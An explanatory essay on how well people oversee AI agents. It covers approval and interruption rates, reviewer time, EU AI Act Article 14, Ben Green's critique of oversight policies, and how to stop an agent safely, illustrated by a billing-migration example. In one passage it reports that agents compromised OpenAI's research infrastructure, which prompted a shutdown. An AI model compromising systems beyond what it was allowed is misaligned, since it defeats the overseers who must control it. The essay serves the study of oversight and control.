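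Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which automatic approval rose from about 20 percent of sessions among new users to over 40 percent among experienced ones, and the interruption rate rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Stepping in when something looks wrong may be a better use of attention than approving every step, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether users stepped in at the right moments.

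AI agents still need a good deal of human help with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on agents used by the company's own researchers. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours. This figure comes from an AI classifier and covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. It shows that people often help agents finish, but not how often they would catch a harmful mistake, because it excludes tasks that failed.

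Those researchers also have limited time to check the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labor. If its staff spent all their time reviewing, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

Knowing the work well seems to make people more critical reviewers. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well and accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. However, they were judging whether code was good enough to use, and it is easier to stay alert for that than for a rare dangerous command. The tools also dated from early 2025.

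Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Human review may therefore correct fewer errors as agents take on work that their supervisors cannot do.

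### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
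- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For most remote biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

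Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but sets no minimum for how often they must succeed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, though they could have rejected all of them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they rely on algorithms too much or override them in the wrong cases. The policies can then make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and someone else to blame when the algorithms fail. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

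Green's argument concerns government decisions about people and does not show that a stop button is useless. An operator who gets a clear alarm may well stop a system in time, even if they would be bad at checking hundreds of its decisions. But Green's demand for evidence is reasonable. Process plants already have to meet a similar demand before they can count on an operator, and Anthropic's experiment shows that an AI company can test its reviewers too.

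### A safe state for a software agent

The "safe state" in Article 14 is the software equivalent of a car's minimal risk condition and is often harder to define. Pausing an agent prevents new actions but leaves its work half finished. Undoing its work can restore an earlier state only if someone saved that state and the effects have not spread. Revoking its passwords and permissions stops the agent from making further changes, including repairs.

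How much stopping an agent helps depends on what it has already done. Anthropic grades harm on a scale where a reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Nobody can undo a leak, so an action that could cause one has to be checked beforehand.

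A company can sometimes stop a very large system with acceptable disruption. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training models, then restored it with more restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, fell sharply while teams adapted. In August, further restrictions on its Astra models cut their processor use by 59.2 percent in a week, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. The shutdown delayed research, but training runs can usually resume after a delay.

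A pause can do more damage when an agent is changing a system that other people depend on. Suppose an agent is moving 20,000 customers from an old billing system to a new one, in batches of 1,000. For each batch, it copies the records, turns on billing in the new system, then turns it off in the old one. Both systems charge their active customers $30 at midnight. At 11:50 p.m., the supervisor sees an unfamiliar error message just after the agent has turned on the new billing for the eighth batch. Those 1,000 customers are now active in both systems.

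| Supervisor's response | What happens at midnight |
|---|---|
| Pause the agent and investigate for 20 minutes | Both systems charge the 1,000 customers, who pay $30,000 too much |
| Revoke the agent's access | The same, and the agent can no longer fix it |
| Let the agent finish the batch | The new system charges each customer once, if the agent is working properly |
| Use a separate program to turn off the new billing for this batch | The old system charges each customer once |

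The supervisor has 10 minutes, which may not be enough to find out what the agent has done to nearly 8,000 accounts. The separate program is a backup controller. It needs its own access to the billing systems so that it still works after the supervisor has revoked the agent's access. Under the switching rule for backup controllers, the agent should start a batch only if this program would still have time to reverse it before midnight.

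The designers could also change the order of the steps so that the agent turns off the old billing before it turns on the new one. A pause between the two would then leave 1,000 customers uncharged for a night, and the company could bill them the next day.
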